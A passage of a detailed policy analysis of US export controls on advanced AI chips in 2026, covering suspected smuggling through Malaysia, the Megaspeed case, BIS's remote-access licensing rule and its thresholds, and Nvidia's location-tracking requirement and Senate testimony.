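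Other evidence places some Blackwells in China. The Vanguard mentions B300s visible on China Telecom's network, but China Telecom also operates abroad, so a network address is imperfect evidence of location. The February official also placed DeepSeek's chips in China, but no official seems to have said where MiniMax's or Ant Group's chips are.

### Malaysian servers in two sets of customs records

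Trade figures can show that goods crossed a border, but not which developer received them. According to Barik, in September 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, compared Malaysia's and China's records of the same trade between April 2024 and June 2025. Economists call such paired records mirror statistics. Each shipment should appear once in the exporting country's records and once in the importing country's, so a large difference needs an explanation.

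China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million worth leaving for China. The two countries recorded broadly similar quantities, so the average value per server was about six times as high in China's records as in Malaysia's.

Epoch AI concluded that the figures were consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Under this explanation, middlemen sent AI servers through Malaysia and declared them there as ordinary computing equipment. Declaring a low value would help disguise them, since an AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The middlemen would have had less reason to make a false declaration in China, where customs officers don't enforce American export law and a buyer may need an accurate invoice to pay a foreign supplier.

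Epoch AI estimated that the suspected trade contained the computing power of about 150,000 H100s. Dividing the $3.2 billion gap by that number gives about $21,000 per H100-equivalent. The INF Tech deal cost about $19,000 per H100-equivalent, and the ByteDance cluster cost about $31,000 if its chips are B200s. So the prices are at least realistic for AI servers, but this doesn't show that the servers contained restricted chips.

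Epoch AI itself cautioned that customs data alone can't prove smuggling. Several innocent explanations are possible, but most of them account for only part of the pattern:

| Explanation | Similar quantities | Sixfold difference in value | Sharp fall after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers declared AI servers as cheap equipment in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new permit rule deterred them |
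| Import values include freight and insurance | Yes | No, these usually add only a few percent | No |
| Goods reached China through a third place, and only China counted them as Malaysian | No, China's quantity should be much higher | Yes | No |
| The servers held H20 chips, legal to export until April 2025 | Yes | No, Malaysia should have recorded high values too | Partly, but the fall should have begun in April |
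| Middlemen bought cheaply in Malaysia and charged Chinese buyers far more, to avoid tax or hide profits | Yes | Yes | Not obviously |

The last explanation is the hardest to dismiss. A company's Malaysian factory might sell servers to the company's own trading firm at a low price, and the trading firm might then sell them to China at full price. Or, if the customer supplied the most expensive parts, the factory might have declared only the value of its own work. Either practice could produce a gap without any restricted chips. Several explanations may be true at once, in which case smuggled chips would make up only part of the $3.2 billion.

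The timing makes smuggling the more likely explanation. The suspected trade declined sharply after Malaysia introduced its export permit for American AI chips in July 2025. The permit gave companies shipping ordinary servers little reason to stop, but it could deter smugglers even if its legal scope was uncertain, because customs officers now had a reason to open the boxes. The decline can't show how much smuggling the rule prevented, since smugglers could have moved to another country or changed what they wrote on the forms.

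Other counts of smuggled chips differ so widely that it's hard to say how typical the Malaysian figures are. An earlier 2026 report by Epoch AI cites the Financial Times' finding that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025, a faster rate than the average in the Malaysian data. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of Epoch AI's gap. Much of that difference comes from the methods used, since C4ADS counted only shipments it could identify as restricted GPUs and could miss servers that smugglers declared as ordinary equipment.

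Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, and another that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in those two years. If both are right, Malaysia can't have been the main route, even if it sent every one of those chips on to China. The two million may include weaker chips.

The ByteDance cluster's 36,000 Blackwells have about the computing power of 82,000 H100s, more than half of what Epoch AI suspects was smuggled through Malaysia in 15 months. A single rental contract can provide much of the computing power that smuggling does, with much less trouble.

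### Seizures and a rack in Shanghai

Smuggling through Malaysia continued after the permit rule. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The officers valued them at about $12.2 million, or roughly $400,000 each. They linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers.

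The false declaration closely resembles the scheme Epoch AI inferred from the trade figures. The servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another, and the customs department wouldn't identify either. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures removed about 800 chips from the trade, a small number compared with 150,000.

One large system certainly reached China. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had made the 72-chip rack Bloomberg had traced to a Shanghai data center, and had originally delivered it to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had shipped the rack as a sample and followed up with smaller deliveries. The company said it had obtained every required export permit and had made the buyer, which it did not name, sign an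 agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

The rack contained GB300s, the same kind of chip that Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring. Its serial number revealed where it had gone, which model weights could never have done. Regular location checks might have flagged the move much earlier, but US law did not require them when the rack left Taiwan.

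## November 2026: licenses for rented computing power

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the headquarters rule still covered chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A spokesperson said BIS was only clarifying requirements "that have been in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead described the Trump administration as closing a gap it had left open for a year.

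The difference matters to anyone who sold chips to such a subsidiary during that year. According to BIS, an unlicensed sale broke the law, whereas NTD says the Commerce Department itself created the opening for such sales. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) takes a position between the two, writing that the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left an ambiguity that the guidance resolved. It is unclear how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime.

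For a Chinese company that wanted Blackwell chips abroad, renting was now the only route that the industry still regarded as lawful.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation, which NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened the case in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring chip shipments. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and by June Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

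Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia are separately investigating whether chips that came through Malaysia went on to undeclared destinations.

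The case became a political scandal in November 2026. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* says that Reuters could not verify the intelligence allegation and that China has denied it. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips, and told news organisations that its business was lawful and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation. Jensen Huang resigned in the week before the new rule came out. He had personally lobbied President Trump to loosen restrictions on chip sales to China, but NPR notes that nobody knows whether Alice Huang influenced that.

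BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, which means suppliers anywhere need a license to send it goods covered by US export rules. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers, such as server makers and resellers. It does not remove servers already running.

Megaspeed acknowledges renting out computing power, but it is suspected of diverting chips, which is an argument for location checks. Coverage of the scandal often conflated rental with diversion. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, for example, reported that Jensen Huang's exit had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. There are also some grounds for suspicion about the rental business. Singapore filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company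 linked to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times. But a loan does not make the borrower Chinese under the headquarters rule.

### A rule already in preparation

The administration was working on a remote-access rule months before the scandal. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, published no later than 28 August 2026, said a small group had been working on the rule "in recent weeks". In November, the outlet's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which relied on two people familiar with the process, said the rule could help the department answer its critics.

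So neither the scandal nor the Republicans' midterm defeat at the start of November prompted the rule, though either may have sped it up or made it stricter. The drafting seems to have begun in the summer, around the time Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using GB300s in Thailand. An access rule would address that kind of use, but the dates alone don't show that the allegation led to the rule.

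The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November with an unusual disclaimer that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, under a September executive order.) WilmerHale takes the disclaimer as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. BIS now has to enforce it, even if the bureau's leaders opposed it.

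The evidence in the document is general. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that rented computing power could help adversaries develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. BIS names no Chinese developer, data center or news report in its summary of the rule or its explanation of the new controls. The press release attributes the problem to rapid advances in cloud computing, although BIS was already answering questions about cloud computing in 2009.

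The National Law Review article that mocks the rule gives a more concrete reason. After the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest. BIS now requires licenses for these four countries and one other because of the risk of diversion.

### The rush to reserve chips

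In the days before the rule came out, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington imposed new restrictions. A major Chinese cloud provider, which none of the sources would name, had discussed locking in such capacity, and other companies had contacted data center operators about reservations. Smaller AI labs were considering the same, according to The Business Times, which carried the report.

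The companies feared that the scandal would make the Senate more likely to pass the Remote Access Security Act. If Congress had passed the bill, BIS would still have had to write regulations before any rental needed a license, so an early contract could have given them months of access without one. Instead, BIS issued a regulation within days. It covers existing contracts as well as new ones, so a customer who reserved 2,000 chips on 12 November is in no better position than one who reserved them on 20 November.

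Traders in China were also stockpiling restricted chips because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling. Restricting rentals could increase demand for those chips. The National Law Review article asks why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently supply the computing power legally from a neighboring country. The new rule removes much of that reason not to smuggle. If it works, location checks will probably matter more.

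### How the rule reaches a rental

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Under that section, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies have a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

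Lawyers call this an end-use control, because the license requirement depends on how the chip will be used. BIS has long used such controls for weapons. A machine tool may ship to a car factory without a license but need one to ship to a missile factory in the same city. Section 744.24 applies the same kind of control to large-scale computing for Chinese companies.

BIS can restrict rentals by licensing the shipment of chips, without the power that the Remote Access Security Act would grant. When a server maker ships B200s to a provider in Osaka, the shipment is an ordinary export or reexport, which BIS may clearly regulate. The shipment needs a license because the provider plans to rent the chips to Tencent. Tencent doesn't need a license to log in, but the provider won't have the chips to rent unless someone gets a license for the shipment.

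BIS's argument is harder to defend when the Chinese customer signs up after the chips are already in place. Suppose a Malaysian provider buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses their business a year later, and signs a contract with a developer in Hangzhou. Although nobody has moved or sold a chip, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the data center's owner or operator needs a license for it. According to WilmerHale, this requirement applies even to an operator that did not help import the chips.

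Section 744.24 drops the May 2025 policy statement's condition that someone must know of a link to weapons or military intelligence. The operator's only new act is to sell a service, which BIS's old cloud opinions had left outside the EAR. A legal challenge to this license requirement would probably have a better chance than a challenge to the one for new shipments. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for the remote access itself, without having to find a transfer.

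The rule also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The two requirements can apply together or separately. The examples below assume new chips and a supplier who knows who the customers are.

| Arrangement | License because of Chinese customers? | License because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian provider installs 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks | No | Yes |
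| The same provider rents 500 of the 2,000 to Chinese companies | No, this is below the threshold | Yes |
| American cloud company installs 2,000 H100s in Johor and rents them all to ByteDance | Yes | No, if the supplier reports the shipment |
| Japanese provider installs 5,000 B200s in Osaka and rents them all to Tencent | Yes | No |
| American cloud company rents 2,000 H100s in Texas to ByteDance | No, the chips never left the country | No |

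### Where 12 million falls

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each

The reported clusters are all well above that. The figures below rest on three assumptions: Chinese companies use every chip in each cluster, the Malaysian servers in the Wall Street Journal's story about hard drives held H100s, and ByteDance's Blackwells are B200s.

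| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest H100 order above the line, in full servers | 760 H100s | 12.03 million | 1.003 |
| Malaysian servers in the hard-drive story | 300 × 8 = 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 B200s at 36,000 TPP | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

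WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a license. The two limits measure different things, since the older one applied to one buyer's purchases in a year and the new one applies to the computing power Chinese companies can use. The new threshold is still low compared with what large developers rent.

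The rule looks less strict when measured by what a customer could train. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 13 months for a training run of 10^25 operations, too long for most companies trying to keep up with the leading models. But DeepSeek's V3 took only about two months on 2,048 H800s, and the same work would take five to six months on 758 H100s. A Chinese developer could still train a model of that size abroad without a license, as long as Chinese companies were not the data center's main users.

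Because TPP is a rate, the threshold doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 750 for three years does not, though the second company gets nearly 60 times as many operations. A limit on total operations would match the size of a training run more closely, but it would be harder to apply when a chip is sold, since nobody knows then how long a customer will rent it.

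The measure also treats chips unequally. A customer crosses the threshold with 223 B300s or 334 B200s, though the two chips are about equally fast at 16-bit precision. Staying below the threshold therefore limits a customer to about a third less 16-bit training power with B300s than with B200s.

### Splitting an order

The rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale reads it as counting all the covered companies at a site together. On that reading, two Chinese startups with 400 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold, even if neither knew about the other. A company also couldn't stay under the threshold by dividing a large order among several subsidiaries.

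A developer might instead try to split the order among several data centers. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" as one. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers and stay below the threshold at each. But to train one model on all 7,000, it would have to connect the sites, which would make them count as linked. It could still use the sites separately for experiments or to run finished models.

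A provider may not know what its customer has connected. Ten competing companies in four countries have no reason to compare customer lists, and the customer could set up the network itself. Large cloud companies, by contrast, routinely link their sites, so a few hundred chips rented to Chinese customers in each of several cities could add up to more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. It also expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be major subjects in the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

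### Checking the customer's customers

A seller of chips usually doesn't know who will rent them. Under the rule, to show that it had no knowledge of a forbidden use, the seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The National Law Review article quotes BIS as saying it wants to prevent evasion "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

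If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. The seller must then resolve the doubt or apply for a license.

These checks might have caught the developer with the suitcases of hard drives, which rented computing power through a Kuala Lumpur company with an offshore parent. Under the new rule, the vendor would have to ask who owned that parent, and an answer of "we don't know" would count against the sale. A false answer supported by convincing documents could still pass.

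The ownership checks cover more companies than the license requirement does. A Vietnamese company in which a Chinese investor holds 30 percent would be flagged, but its computing would not count toward the 12 million if its ultimate parent were in Vietnam. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies that people or entities in listed countries own or control, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the narrower test of headquarters and ultimate parent. Suppliers who follow the broader description will turn away some business that BIS would have allowed. The test depends on the company rather than its users' location, so computing used by ByteDance's engineers in London counts, while computing used by a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai does not.

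BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from having someone else do the training. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule reaches customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries. Suppose a Singapore startup rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a bank in Shanghai. The startup's parent is in Singapore, but supplying the chips still requires a license because the computing is for a Chinese company. The server maker would have to learn about the bank from the data center, which would have to learn about it from the startup, and each of them has a commercial reason not to ask too many questions.

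If a sale doesn't require a license, the supplier must still warn the buyer that a later switch to large-scale computing for Chinese companies would require one. The buyer then can't easily claim it didn't know. BIS can also tell a company by letter that particular shipments need a license, which lets the agency act on intelligence about one data center without publishing what it knows.

### The exemption for recommender systems

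Chinese companies may still use any number of chips abroad for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok or suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers these systems less of a threat than general AI models. The exemption covers only systems "exclusively designed" and "exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial content, products or services. It excludes anything that generates new content, and anyone who relies on it must file a notice with BIS.

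ByteDance could benefit more than most, because its core business is recommendation and it reportedly has the largest Blackwell cluster. If it splits that cluster between recommendation and training Doubao, what is exempt depends on how BIS interprets "exclusively". WilmerHale describes an exemption for data centers that provide computing only for recommendation systems, so a mixed site might not qualify at all. The National Law Review (2026) describes an exemption for computing access used exclusively for those systems, which could let ByteDance leave the recommendation chips out of the count.

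Verifying the use would be difficult in either case. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. A location check would show the same building both times, and a customer list the same customer. To tell the difference, someone would have to examine what the chips were computing. In July 2025, the sponsors of the Chip Security Act dropped a provision to study such "workload verification", so BIS has no established way to check the use on which its exemption depends.

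### Chips already in place

Data centers that were providing more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license, and a pending application does not meet the deadline. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out may proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

BIS warns that data centers which continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition they would be violating. The new section doesn't seem to contain one that applies to a data center whose customers were the same on 18 and 20 November, since there has been no new export and no change of use. BIS seems to be relying on its control over the next shipment.

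That threat should work on a provider that plans to expand and needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. It should work less well on a company that owns one cluster, has already paid for the hardware, and has a three-year contract with one Chinese developer. If that developer uses more than half of the computing power, the original sale was a violation under BIS's reading of the 2023 control, and a license now would not undo it. The company might hesitate to apply, because applying would disclose the earlier years of use to BIS.

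BIS reviews applications for large rentals case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to buy the same chips. The rule doesn't ban large rentals, and BIS could grant licenses for them freely or almost never. The Korea Times reported that President Trump left for Asia the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. Granting licenses one by one could help officials bargain with Beijing, though there is no evidence that BIS chose case-by-case review for this reason.

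### Five countries, and the effect on partners

The requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is meant to prevent diversion, and it applies whatever the chips are for. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider national security, the strength of each country's export controls, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

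BIS can now attach conditions to licenses in Malaysia, as it did with H200 sales to China. It could require regular location checks there without waiting for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, as long as their suppliers send BIS a monthly report. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to see what was supposed to arrive at an American company's site in Johor, but not whether the chips are still there a year later.

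The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian ones, which must wait for a license to buy the same servers to serve the same local customers. American companies still cannot rent freely to Chinese companies, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators.

The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but puts five countries in a position much like that rule's second tier, which the Commerce Department had criticized. One of them is Singapore, although its police took part in the inspection of Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that any country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls, and that people or companies involved could end up on the Entity List.

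The rule affects other partners differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a license, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. It expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel because of a part of the rule unrelated to rental. BIS narrowed the group of designers whose advanced chips foreign factories may treat as uncontrolled, to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made there. Designers based in Israel can't join the "authorized" group, so they need individual approval. According to Katten's lawyers, data centers in allied countries may still buy American chips and mainly have to review their customers.

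### Malaysia's disclosure duty

The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The announcement came during the Megaspeed scandal, while Malaysia was investigating whether chips had left the country under false declarations.

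Comparing a data center's chip imports with its power use gives a rough check for diversion. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a data center that imported 2,400 H100s should draw about 3.4 megawatts when the chips are busy. If the meter shows half a megawatt month after month, most of the chips are idle or gone. That would give an inspector a reason to visit, and the check wouldn't require Nvidia's cooperation or any software on the chips.

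The power check can easily give a wrong result. Chips use less power when customers are few, a large data center has plenty of other equipment drawing power, and an operator who had sent the chips to China could run cheaper servers in their place. The check would work best against a scheme like the one alleged in the DeepSeek case, which would empty a whole site.

Malaysia cannot tell who is using the chips from power use, since a cluster in Johor draws the same current whether the customer is a bank in Kuala Lumpur or ByteDance. It would have to ask data centers for their customers' names. American suppliers must now ask for information about those customers, but the Malaysian duty, as the minister described it, covers only hardware and electricity.

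## November and December 2026: Nvidia's new terms and the defense bill

Nvidia began limiting foreign cloud providers' dependence on Chinese customers months before BIS issued its rule. In the summer of 2026, its sales representatives and regional managers told providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China. The Financial Times reported this, citing people familiar with the discussions, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. The oral instruction applies worldwide but only to future agreements, so providers could continue existing leases to Chinese developers.

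### The 51 percent condition

The figure resembles BIS's majority-user test, but Nvidia counts revenue and BIS counts computing power. Suppose a provider rents 600 of its 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer at a bulk price of $2 an hour and the other 400 to other customers at $3.50. The developer uses 60 percent of the computing power but accounts for 46 percent of the revenue. The provider would meet Nvidia's terms, but BIS would say the chips had needed a license.

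The condition is also much looser than BIS's volume threshold for large providers. A company with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers at the price it charges everyone else. That comes to about 176 million aggregate TPP, nearly 15 times the level at which BIS requires a license.

TechRadar describes the other 51 percent both as revenue from customers outside China and as services to non-Chinese companies. Revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would count under the first description but not the second. It is also unclear whether all of a company's revenue counts. If it does, a telecoms company like Indosat could meet the condition with revenue from phone subscribers, even if INF Tech used every GPU in Jakarta.

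Even so, the condition seems to have worried small providers. One in Singapore complained that it was hard to find enough international customers outside America, and that the condition "will definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly. Nvidia had also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year. Nvidia didn't address the condition in the reply TechRadar quotes, but praised a US policy of encouraging cloud providers to "win business everywhere they can".

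According to the same report, a "rack" of B300s that cost about $600,000 internationally sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026. The "rack" must be an eight-chip server, since a 72-chip rack would cost several times as much as the international price. For $2.8 million, a Chinese company could have rented eight B200s for almost 13 years at the price in Datasection's Osaka contract. Someone who pays that much for a server either can't rent enough chips or has a strong reason to own them. This was only one sale, but it suggests that renting was already a poor substitute for some buyers a month before BIS restricted rentals.

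### Fleet Intelligence becomes a requirement

On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions in the House, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its location software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company said the purpose was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Operators can use the tool to show BIS auditors which Nvidia products they have and where. Nvidia will also continue to send people to customers' sites after delivery.

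The free software had been optional until then, and Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is a small part of the total, since Epoch AI estimated that Malaysia alone imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

The operator installs an open-source program on each server. The program reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to a service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but it can cryptographically check that the hardware is genuine only on Blackwell and Rubin. An inventory of Hopper servers therefore requires more trust in the operator, although other demonstrations have verified the identity of Hopper H100s.

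Nvidia gave no start date and no details of how auditors would confirm a location. It also disclosed no penalties for refusing, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out. The most obvious way for Nvidia to pressure a customer is to refuse its next order. That would work on a neocloud that wants to grow, but not on a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear. Nvidia would have to make sure such a company's servers were reporting from the start, and keep monitoring them after the first inspection.

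Richard Rudometkin heads global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new BIS rule was "vilifying an entire region" and slowing buyers who had passed every check. BIS doesn't seem to have promised easier licenses for sites that use Fleet Intelligence. If it did, honest operators would have a better reason to install the software than Nvidia's instructions alone.

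### What an inventory adds to an access rule

A location tool can help BIS check what a data center reports about its customers. Suppose a provider in Johor says it has 1,000 B200s and rents 300 to a developer in Hangzhou. The 300 chips have 10.8 million aggregate TPP, just under the threshold, and are less than a third of the total. If Fleet Intelligence finds only 500 chips at the site, the developer is renting 60 percent of them, which makes it the majority user. The provider also has to explain what happened to the other 500.

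An inventory could also help BIS focus its audits on larger sites. A site with 300 B200s can't exceed the volume threshold by itself, even if every customer is Chinese.

| What BIS needs to know | Does Fleet Intelligence help? |
|---|---|
| Which chips are at the site, and their aggregate TPP | Yes, for chips that run the software |
| Whether chips have left | Partly, since missing chips may be broken or switched off |
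| How much of the computing power Chinese companies use | Only by giving the total to compare with customer contracts |
| Who ultimately owns a customer | No |
| Whether a customer has linked the site to others | Not by itself |
| Whether the chips run a recommender system or train a language model | Not by itself |

If the data includes how busy each chip is, as health monitoring usually does, thousands of chips working at a steady high load for two months would suggest a training run. Connecting that run to Moonshot or to a bank in Kuala Lumpur would still require a contract, a payment record or a login address. Even a perfect inventory of the chips would not reveal a false customer name in the contract.

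### Nvidia asks Congress for a law

In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply BIS's remote-access rule worldwide. It urged Congress to "pass legislation to provide statutory authorization for the new remote access rules". A year earlier, it had defended foreign clouds that served Chinese customers.

A law would give Nvidia some certainty. Lawyers doubt whether BIS can treat a change of cloud customer as an export, so companies might spend money complying with a rule that a court later strikes down. Nvidia also had an obvious political reason to sound cooperative that week. It didn't specify in its statement which legislation it would support. The House's Remote Access Security Act would give BIS very broad powers, while a short bill confirming the November rule would leave the threshold and exemptions much as they are.

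According to IANS, Nvidia also said it trusted Congress to set limits on "which chips can be exported to countries of concern and in what quantities". This is a concession, because Nvidia lobbied hard against one such limit in 2025.

### The hearing on 3 December

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by listing chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" as separate ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He said there had been reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on AI models.

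This is more direct than anything said in the House's January debate on remote access, when no speaker cited a press report. Scott named no newspaper or company, but the countries he listed match the published accounts. By December the reports had evidently become part of his argument for controls, though his committee had held the House's remote-access bill since January without voting on it.

Most of the published testimony concerned smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. In December 2025, Nvidia had called the smuggling method alleged in the DeepSeek story far-fetched. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had never knowingly diverted chips.

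Huang blamed the length of the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems and sell those to clouds and data centers. He said the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If Nvidia knows so little about buyers beyond its direct customers, it may also have trouble enforcing the Fleet Intelligence requirement. A neocloud often buys its servers from a manufacturer or reseller, so Nvidia would need those companies to pass on the requirement and report who the buyer is.

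Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after the company stopped Nvidia's inspectors from opening certain boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to Huang's account in Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Location-check software wouldn't have revealed their contents either, because a chip must be installed and running to respond to a check. Regular checks could only have shown that chips Nvidia expected to come online hadn't. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

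Business Today attributes no view on rental to Huang. A line in his opening statement about "the methods China and others might employ to obtain restricted technology", quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), could cover rental too. Nvidia's 30 November announcement is therefore a better source for its position on rental than the reported testimony.

House members who had questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, that week told reporters that Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS. The interviews were private, so outsiders can't compare the two men's answers. Brian Mast thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, and Moolenaar accused it of "a pattern of disregard for national security".

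### Three chip bills in the defense package

Shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott approved adding three chip bills to the final version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). He was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, according to Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations. Huang's public testimony came too late to influence that decision.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would direct US officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign suppliers. Negotiators softened that bill so that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines,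 may ask permission to service restricted equipment in China instead of being banned outright from doing so.

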